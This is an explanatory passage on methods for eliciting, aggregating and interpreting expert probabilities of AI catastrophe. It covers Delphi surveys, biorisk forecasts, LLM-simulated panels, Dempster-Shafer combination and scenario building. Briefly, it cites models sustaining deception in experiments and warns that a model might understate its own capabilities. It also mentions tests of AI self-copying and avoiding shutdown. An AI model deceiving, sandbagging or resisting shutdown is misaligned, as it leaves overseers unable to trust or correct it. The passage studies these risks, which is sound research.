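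The geometric mean can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent. For estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent, it gives a 1.5 per cent chance of catastrophe and an 89.4 per cent chance of no catastrophe, a total of only 91 per cent. Analysts can avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converting it back to a probability, which gives a 1.7 per cent chance of catastrophe.

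The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two groups is right and nobody can tell which. But it depends mostly on the highest estimates. If one expert in ten says 10 per cent and the others say one in a million, the mean is about 1 per cent. The geometric mean is more suitable if each expert's figure is a noisy estimate of the same quantity, but it is zero if any expert answers zero. For a rare disaster, the choice of formula can affect the result more than the experts' discussion does, so readers need to see the individual estimates as well.

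### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest elicitation on AI risk discussed here so far. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risks for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on them. The elicitation had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

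The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or "global democratic collapse".

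They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In later rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their own answers.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic harm. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

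| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

With mitigations, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent. No risk fell below 5 per cent. The experts considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and they gave governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for prevention.

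Saeri and colleagues caution that the probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". This makes the intervals easy to misread. The range from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction.

The figures are also arithmetic means, so they can be high even if most experts gave low answers. If eight out of ten experts said 5 per cent and two said 85, the mean would be 21 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. They set no threshold for consensus on these questions, so it would be wrong to say that the experts "agreed" on 21.5 per cent.

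Two features of the survey add further uncertainty. The organisers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid anchoring the answers, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind. In later rounds, they also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. Stable answers are therefore only weak evidence that experts reconsidered and still held the same view.

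### Do the 24 probabilities fit together?

One way to test a set of probabilities is to work out what they imply together. Under business as usual, 18 risks are at 10 per cent or more and the other six at 5 per cent or more. If the risks were independent and exactly at those minimum values, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89

or 89 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn against inferring a high one, because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. In the extreme case, where every other catastrophe could happen only as part of the one from dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be 21.5 per cent. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with anything from 21.5 per cent upwards, which is a very wide range for a question that policymakers would surely ask. A future survey could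 ask for the total directly and show experts any conflict with their separate answers.

The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". "Competitive dynamics" is mainly a cause of other harms, since a race between developers hurts people when someone releases an unsafe system. One disaster could therefore count under three headings. But the overall risk would be high even with heavy overlap. If the 24 risks amounted to only five independent ones at 15 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 56 per cent.

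The definition of catastrophe also makes the numbers hard to compare. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an AI incident on that scale would count as a catastrophe for its cost alone, even with far fewer than a million deaths. An expert on cyberattacks who imagines the financial loss and an expert on weapons who imagines the deaths are estimating very different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

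The scale did not fit AI welfare, which concerns possible harm to AI systems, because none of its ten types of harm included AI systems as potential victims. Saeri and colleagues advise against reading the low ratings for AI welfare as a sign that the issue is unimportant.

### Who joins the panel

People who accept an invitation to a survey on AI risk may worry more about the subject than those who decline. Saeri and colleagues could track two of their recruitment channels, through which 163 of the 826 people they invited took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Nearly four fifths of the panel were from Europe or North America.

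The disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's group of 22 shows how much a panel's average estimate could depend on who is recruited. If a quarter of a panel held the concerned group's view (20 per cent) and the rest held the sceptical group's (0.12 per cent), the average would be about 5 per cent. If three quarters held the concerned group's view, it would be about 15 per cent.

Asking only specialists could raise the estimates further, because people often study the risks that worry them. But one result from Saeri and colleagues suggests the opposite. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the 24 risks, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked only twentieth in severity when rated by people who knew the subject. The two questions differed, however, and non-specialists may have chosen overreliance because they often hear about it.

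Comparisons with other panels are difficult. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments whose participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. The different definition must explain some of the gap, and the choice of participants probably does too. Domain experts have often given higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

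### How wording changes the answer

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, show that the wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the choice of respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, describes the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation, and their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

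An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a 69-year gap between the dates given for tasks and for occupations is hard to justify. The question about occupations may bring to mind nurses, judges and priests, while "tasks" suggests work suited to a computer. Neither date is obviously right, and quoting only one hides most of the uncertainty.

The survey's answers on extinction were even more clearly inconsistent. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent. An outcome with a particular cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Different groups answered the two questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but mentioning a mechanism probably made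 the disaster easier to imagine.

Order and starting values can have similar effects. Some participants in Murray and colleagues' workshop felt pushed to raise their estimate for each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The 25 per cent baseline may also have anchored their estimates. Organisers can shuffle the order, or ask for the same quantity in two ways and let the experts resolve any conflict.

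### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

A more specific question leaves less room for different interpretations. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They asked first without conditions, then on the assumption that AI had reached certain abilities.

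The median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also reports how safeguards changed the experts' estimates. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also protected their models against attempts to get around safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

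Conditional forecasts make it possible to check whether the experts' beliefs fit together. Let q be the probability that AI reaches the virologists' level in time. The overall risk is an average of the risks with and without that ability:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × (risk without the ability)

The last term cannot be negative, so q can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20 per cent. (Group medians need not satisfy this rule exactly.) A low q fits most participants' belief that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

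If the experts meant what they had said, the overall risk estimate should then have risen towards 1.5 per cent. Yet when the institute later asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a similar epidemic in 2028, the median was again 0.3 per cent. This may be partly because these were different people. People who imagine AI passing a hard test may also picture a system with many other skills, and then find the real system less impressive. Conditional forecasts are therefore an unreliable guide to what experts will believe once the condition is met.

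### The forecasters' record

Forecasters expected AI to succeed on the virology test later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters what share of participants would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

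| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People can underestimate how fast AI improves on a test while overestimating how much that improvement helps a beginner in the lab. Raising every estimate because "experts underestimate AI" would fix the first error but make the second worse.

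Virologists did worst in the trial forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people in 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the questions with known answers by mid-2025. These were 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and they concerned the near term. Accuracy on them is some evidence of good judgement, but it does not show who is right about the end of the century.

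Parry and colleagues' survey also allows a rough test of Cooke's recommendation to weight people by past accuracy. The 15 forecasters who did best on 12 questions about the trial put the risk of a major epidemic in 2028 at 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole sample. Individuals differed by much more than that, with a quarter of the sample giving 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter giving 1 per cent or more.

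Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. A small revision is reasonable, because the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled the novices' success rate. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI increased success fivefold, the forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7 per cent.

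Calibration is much harder to check for rare events than for laboratory results, for the same reason that a short record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.3 per cent. The chance that none of them happens is 74 per cent if she is right, and still 37 per cent if her estimates are about three times too low.

### Language models as simulated experts

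Human panels are slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and a US assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could do the work instead. Each simulated panel has five members, all run by the same model, which is told to answer as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and so on. The model also summarises the answers between rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses simulated experts, alongside human ones.

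Lorenz and Fritz first used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20. Most of this accuracy came from knowing the agents' names. Using the names is sensible because they are good evidence of skill, but they make the task much easier than estimating how many criminals will attack hospitals.

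They then repeated Murray and colleagues' elicitation. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, whereas the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group. In a larger study of ransomware, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human medians for most probabilities but diverged on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers. These are among the quantities for which analysts have the least other evidence.

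Simulated panels are also too uniform. In the ransomware study, two personas run by the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by 0.5 points after they saw the panel's feedback. The same persona run by two different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, and their agreement makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In the benchmark tests, the ranges the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

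Circularity is also a problem, because language models learn from the papers, threat reports and forecasts that human experts write. A simulated panel that agrees with a human one may only be repeating the same published opinions. Lorenz and Fritz used two human studies that came out after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but the human and simulated panels could still share the errors of the older literature. If analysts publish simulated estimates and developers train new models on them, later panels will appear to confirm earlier ones.

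Using AI models to estimate how dangerous AI is creates a further circularity. If a model understates what models can do, because it lacks information or because it learned in training to play down its abilities, its answers could help a developer justify releasing it. Using models from several developers would reduce this danger but not remove it, because they are trained on much of the same text. Simulated estimates should therefore not count as extra votes on a human panel. Human panels are not entirely free of the problem either, since Saeri and colleagues gave their experts AI-written summaries of the other participants' comments, along with the original comments.

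Simulated panels are more convincing as a way to test a questionnaire before experts spend time on it. According to the background information in the ransomware study, 30 per cent of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. Finding the same ambiguity with a human panel could have taken another round of the study.

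## Probability when ignorance dominates

A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe may have a lot of evidence or almost none, and the figure looks the same either way. Some researchers want experts who give a probability to also state how much they do not know. Others want governments to ignore such probabilities.

### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the problem with a six-sided die. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) An analyst has seen only three of the sides. One has a star and two are blank. She can describe her expectation of a star on the next roll with three different numbers:

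- Her belief is 1/6, because she knows of one star among six sides. Belief in this technical sense measures the evidence for a claim.
- Its plausibility is 4/6. Two sides are certainly blank, but all of the other four could have stars. Plausibility measures what remains after subtracting the evidence against a claim.
- Her probability estimate is 1/3, if she assumes that the hidden sides resemble the three she has seen.

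Two kinds of uncertainty cause the difference. Randomness is uncertainty about which side will come up, and ignorance is uncertainty about what is on the hidden sides. Turning the die over would remove the ignorance, but the next roll would still be random. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe ignorance as a property of the analysts, so one person can be more ignorant than another about the same die.

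The estimate of 1/3 depends on what she assumes about the hidden sides, and other assumptions give different estimates from the same observations. Laplace's rule gives each hidden side a (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 40 per cent chance of having a star, which makes the overall probability 37 per cent. If she instead considers a star and a blank equally likely on each hidden side, the overall probability is 42 per cent.

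Most real risks combine randomness and ignorance. Lohn points out that computer break-ins are common enough to study statistically, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe is mostly a matter of ignorance. He cites an experiment in which models kept up a deception about 85 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure that rate, but they don't know when a model would start to deceive people outside a test, or how society would respond.

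### Certainty for, certainty against and ignorance

Lohn proposes that experts divide their judgement into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). The other quantities follow from this triplet:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Very different triplets can produce the same probability:

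| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives the upper triplet claims to have all the relevant information, which favours safety by three to one. An expert who gives the lower triplet has hardly any evidence and cannot rule out the catastrophe. A government might act on the first judgement immediately but respond to the second by paying for more research, since a single good study could completely change that judgement.

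The 25 per cent in the lower row is also fragile because it is the ratio of two tiny numbers. If the expert divided her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability would be 50 per cent. When ignorance is close to 1, only the triplet is informative, not the probability calculated from it.

An analyst can also add ignorance to an expert's answer. Suppose an expert says 20 per cent and claims no ignorance, which gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who considers her only 30 per cent reliable multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The probability is still 20 per cent, but the plausibility rises from 20 to 76 per cent.

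The mathematics comes from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, who developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Sentz and Ferson give the example of a system that has failed because of one of three components. An expert gives component A a weight of 0.3 and knows nothing about B and C. The usual approach is to divide the remaining 0.7 equally, which gives B and C a precise 0.35 each on the basis of no knowledge at all. Dempster-Shafer theory instead gives the weight of 0.7 to the set {B, C}. If m(S) is the weight on a set S, then for any claim X

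Bel(X) = Σ m(S), over all sets S that lie entirely inside X

Pl(X) = Σ m(S), over all sets S that overlap with X

Component B therefore has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7. In Lohn's triplet, ignorance is the weight on the set {catastrophe, no catastrophe}.

Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that forecasters have had more practice with probabilities. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

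### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard forecasts of human extinction by AI, though they do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and none of these is available for extinction by AI.

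People have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree, and past cases can still inform individual steps, but people rarely argue about the steps that have good data. For loss of control, the two invented lists discussed earlier gave 1 and 75 per cent, so past cases may support a wide range but not a single figure.

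Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and governance. They add that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong.

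That last point counts against very low estimates as well as high ones. If w is the chance that a model is wrong, the overall risk is

p = (1 − w) × p(according to the model) + w × p(if the model is wrong)

Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong and the risk is actually 10 per cent. The overall risk is then about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the model's figure. The 10 per cent is a guess, so this calculation cannot make up for the missing theory, but it shows why "one in a million" is hard to defend without a reliable theory.

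Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record can help. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe her, because skill with elections may not carry over to aliens. For rare events, the record may not even show who is better. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities of events, which are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. One reports the probabilities exactly, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. On the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for giving a high probability to what happens, each would need around 100 million forecasts before the better one had a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead.

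This number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every question had a true probability below 1 per cent, and organisers could find that many about floods, bankruptcies and similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling systematic overestimation of rare risks "empirically undetectable". But their point about elections and aliens holds, since a good record on floods is weak evidence of good judgement about AI.

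*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends stating probabilities because doing so lets others check who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting AI milestones. The two sides still disagree about whether skill at forecasting milestones carries over to forecasting extinction, which nobody can test directly.

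A different reply is that governments cannot avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The rule is worth its price if

p × 0.5 × $1,000 billion > $10 billion

which means p > 2 per cent. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost acts as if the risk were below 2 per cent, whether or not it has ever discussed a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement too. They advise against restricting AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers objected that uncertainty cuts both ways and leaves no room for confidence about that either.

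The reply shows only that rejecting the rule implies a risk below 2 per cent, which could be 1.9 per cent or one in a billion. Governments also have to consider more than expected cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they can examine, and that a forecaster's unexplained number does not provide one. They recommend policies that help at many levels of risk, even a negligible one, which governments can choose without knowing p. But some measures, such as the $10 billion rule, are worthwhile only when the risk is high. For that rule, somebody has to judge whether p is above 2 per cent, and critics can challenge that judgement more easily if it is written down.

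### Combining experts who contradict each other

An analyst with triplets from several experts needs a way to combine them. Dempster's rule multiplies the parts of two triplets with each other and sorts the products by whether they agree. The conflict K is the total for the combinations in which one expert is certain of a catastrophe and the other is certain there will be none:

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂) / (1 − K)

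N = (N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂) / (1 − K)

I = I₁I₂ / (1 − K)

Dividing by 1 − K removes the conflict and scales up everything else. Ronald Yager proposed leaving out the division and adding K to ignorance, on the view that conflicting experts leave us knowing less. Lohn applies both rules to two invented experts who say 15 and 20 per cent:

| What the experts mean by the other 85 and 80 per cent | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Yager: belief, plausibility |
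|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% |
| Certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% |

The belief ranges from 3 to 32 per cent even though the experts gave the same two numbers each time. Most of the difference comes from what they meant by those numbers, which an analyst can find out by asking them.

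It may seem strange that two experts who say 15 and 20 per cent can together arrive at 4.2 per cent. When the experts have no ignorance, Dempster's rule treats 50 per cent as the neutral starting point, so both answers count as evidence against a catastrophe. If the experts had instead started from 1 per cent, and independent evidence had raised them to 15 and 20, the combined odds would be

(0.15/0.85) × (0.20/0.80) / (0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.4

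or a probability of 81 per cent. An analyst who combines experts in this way without knowing where they started could be wrong by a factor of 19.

Both rules also require the experts to have independent evidence. Specialists in AI risk read many of the same papers, so counting each specialist as a new source would exaggerate their combined knowledge. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the two experts with 30 per cent reliability, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their individual triplets.

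The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose example Sentz and Ferson retell. Two doctors examine the same patient. One gives meningitis 99 per cent and a brain tumour 1 per cent. The other gives concussion 99 per cent and a brain tumour 1 per cent. The only diagnosis on which they overlap is the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Everything else is conflict, so K = 0.9999 and the combined belief in a tumour is

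0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1

The rule makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very improbable.

This result would follow if both doctors were infallible, because the first ruled out concussion and the second ruled out meningitis, which leaves only a tumour. But two infallible doctors would hardly ever disagree this much, so their conflict is strong evidence that at least one of them is wrong. Dempster's rule discards that evidence when it divides by 1 − K.

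Yager's rule treats the conflict between the doctors as ignorance. It gives the tumour a belief of 0.01 per cent and assigns the other 99.99 per cent to ignorance, so the patient learns little more than that she needs another examination. Alternatively, the analyst can allow for error before combining the diagnoses. Reducing each doctor's assumed reliability only slightly, to 90 per cent, makes the result of Dempster's rule much more sensible: meningitis and concussion each get a belief of 47 per cent, the tumour gets 1 per cent, and the remaining 5 per cent goes to ignorance.

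The same failure is harder to notice when the experts are judging AI. Suppose one expert is 99 per cent certain of a catastrophe, the other is 99 per cent certain there will be none, and neither reports any ignorance. Dempster's rule produces [0.5, 0.5, 0], which looks like a moderate compromise between fully informed experts. Yager's rule produces about [0.01, 0.01, 0.98]. Anyone who publishes a combined belief should therefore publish K with it.

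### Probability ranges

Experts can also express ignorance by giving a lower and an upper probability. One way to define these is through bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a star comes up on the die. The lower probability is the most a cautious analyst would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least she would accept for selling one. With three sides hidden, she might buy at 17 cents, sell at 67, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Someone with a single probability of 33 per cent would buy at 32 cents and sell at 34.

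*The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* shows that the bounds from Dempster-Shafer theory correspond to lower and upper probabilities. Lohn warns that this correspondence can fail when analysts combine conflicting expert opinions. In Zadeh's example, Dempster's rule gives a tumour diagnosis lower and upper bounds that are both 100 per cent, which is absurd.

Ranges are useful when a decision has a break-even point. For the $10 billion rule, that point was 2 per cent. A range from 3 to 20 per cent is entirely above it and supports the rule, while a range from 0.01 to 1 per cent is entirely below it and counts against the rule, so the government doesn't need a more precise estimate in either case. If the range runs from 0.1 to 25 per cent, the government needs a further principle, such as preparing for the upper end, or it can fund research that might narrow the range. One weakness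 of ranges is that a forecaster can avoid ever being wrong by giving one as wide as 0 to 100 per cent.

A range also doesn't show whether she considers some values in it more likely than others. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but prefers to show a whole distribution because averages can mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For example, someone who gives equal weight to risks of 0.01 and 10 per cent has an average of 5 per cent, though she doesn't believe the risk is 5 per cent. The average is still the relevant figure if a government must decide on the $10 billion rule today. If it can wait and find out which of the two estimates is right, the spread shows how much that knowledge would be worth. Lohn objects that distributions usually have a shape that nobody can justify.

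### What the 250-fold gap consists of

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, documents in unusual detail how 22 people in a Forecasting Research Institute project disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic started at 0.1 per cent and the median concerned participant at 25 per cent, 250 times as high. Eight weeks of reading and debate moved the medians only to 0.12 and 20 per cent. By the end, the highest sceptic was at 2 per cent and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4. The organisers had deliberately chosen people who disagreed, so the gap does not measure how far apart experts in general are.

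Differences in what each side knew seem to explain a small part of this gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring them closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each side, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent. This is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising one could move people further.

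Much of the gap seems to come from priors, the probabilities people hold before they consider the specific evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. This is the reference class problem again. Evidence changes a prior according to

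new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The sceptics would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the concerned group from 25 to 77 per cent. The ratio between their estimates would fall from 250 to about 78, while the gap in percentage points would triple. People can therefore respond to evidence in the same way and still appear to move further apart. To bring the sceptics up to 25 per cent, the evidence would have to be 333 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

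The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this follows from their positions, because sceptics can point to a history without such catastrophes, while anyone who expects a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. If so, debating the same arguments further will probably not help much, but testing single steps in them might.

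The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1 and 32 per cent, a ratio of only 32. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30 and 40 per cent. The two groups thus agree much more about whether AI will eventually do great harm than about whether it will end civilisation this century.

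The form of the answer can have an even larger effect. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimated probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage and 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". This effect cannot explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, who answered the same question, but it is a good reason not to compare figures from different surveys.

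People can also understand the same question differently. Lohn shows mathematically that the two groups could believe equally in a catastrophe despite the 250-fold gap between their probabilities. A sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and a concerned participant with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has one of 25 per cent. They would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they do not know. Lohn thinks, based on the groups' actual arguments, that they also differ in belief, but nobody asked the participants for the other parts of their triplets.

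A forecast can also be ambiguous about the human response it assumes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the reaction of policymakers and the public to AI risk. If a forecast is low because the forecaster expects governments to act, governments cannot use it as a reason to do nothing. Saeri and colleagues dealt with this in their survey by asking for separate estimates with and without new measures against AI risks.

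## Scenario analysis

The two futures that Saeri and colleagues described to their experts were very simple scenarios. A scenario describes a sequence of events that could happen but is not a prediction, so analysts can write one before anyone can assign it a probability.

### How a scenario differs from a forecast

Suppose criminals steal a copy of the security firm's agent, use it to break into a software supplier that serves six hospitals, and shut down all six for a week. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this is a scenario (sᵢ) without its probability (pᵢ).

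A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "there is a 3 per cent chance of this by 2028". A worst case is the most harmful scenario an analyst is willing to consider, perhaps the same attack during a pandemic. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), a threat model includes an adversary who intends to cause harm. The story of the six hospitals is a threat model because it includes criminals. If the agent had strayed into the supplier's network during a routine test, the story would still be a scenario but not a threat model. Some researchers use "threat model" more loosely, for any path to an AI catastrophe.

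### Three ways to build scenarios

The simplest method is to pick the two most important uncertainties and combine their possible outcomes into scenarios. For a hospital, the two uncertainties might be the future skill of AI agents used by criminals and how quickly software suppliers fix weaknesses. The hospital controls neither, so it needs to consider every combination.

| | Suppliers repair quickly | Suppliers repair slowly |
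|---|---|---|
| Criminals' agents stay clumsy | Calm: few attacks succeed | Leaks: familiar kinds of break-in continue |
| Criminals' agents become skilled | Race: attackers have only days to use a new weakness | Siege: one group can shut many hospitals at once |

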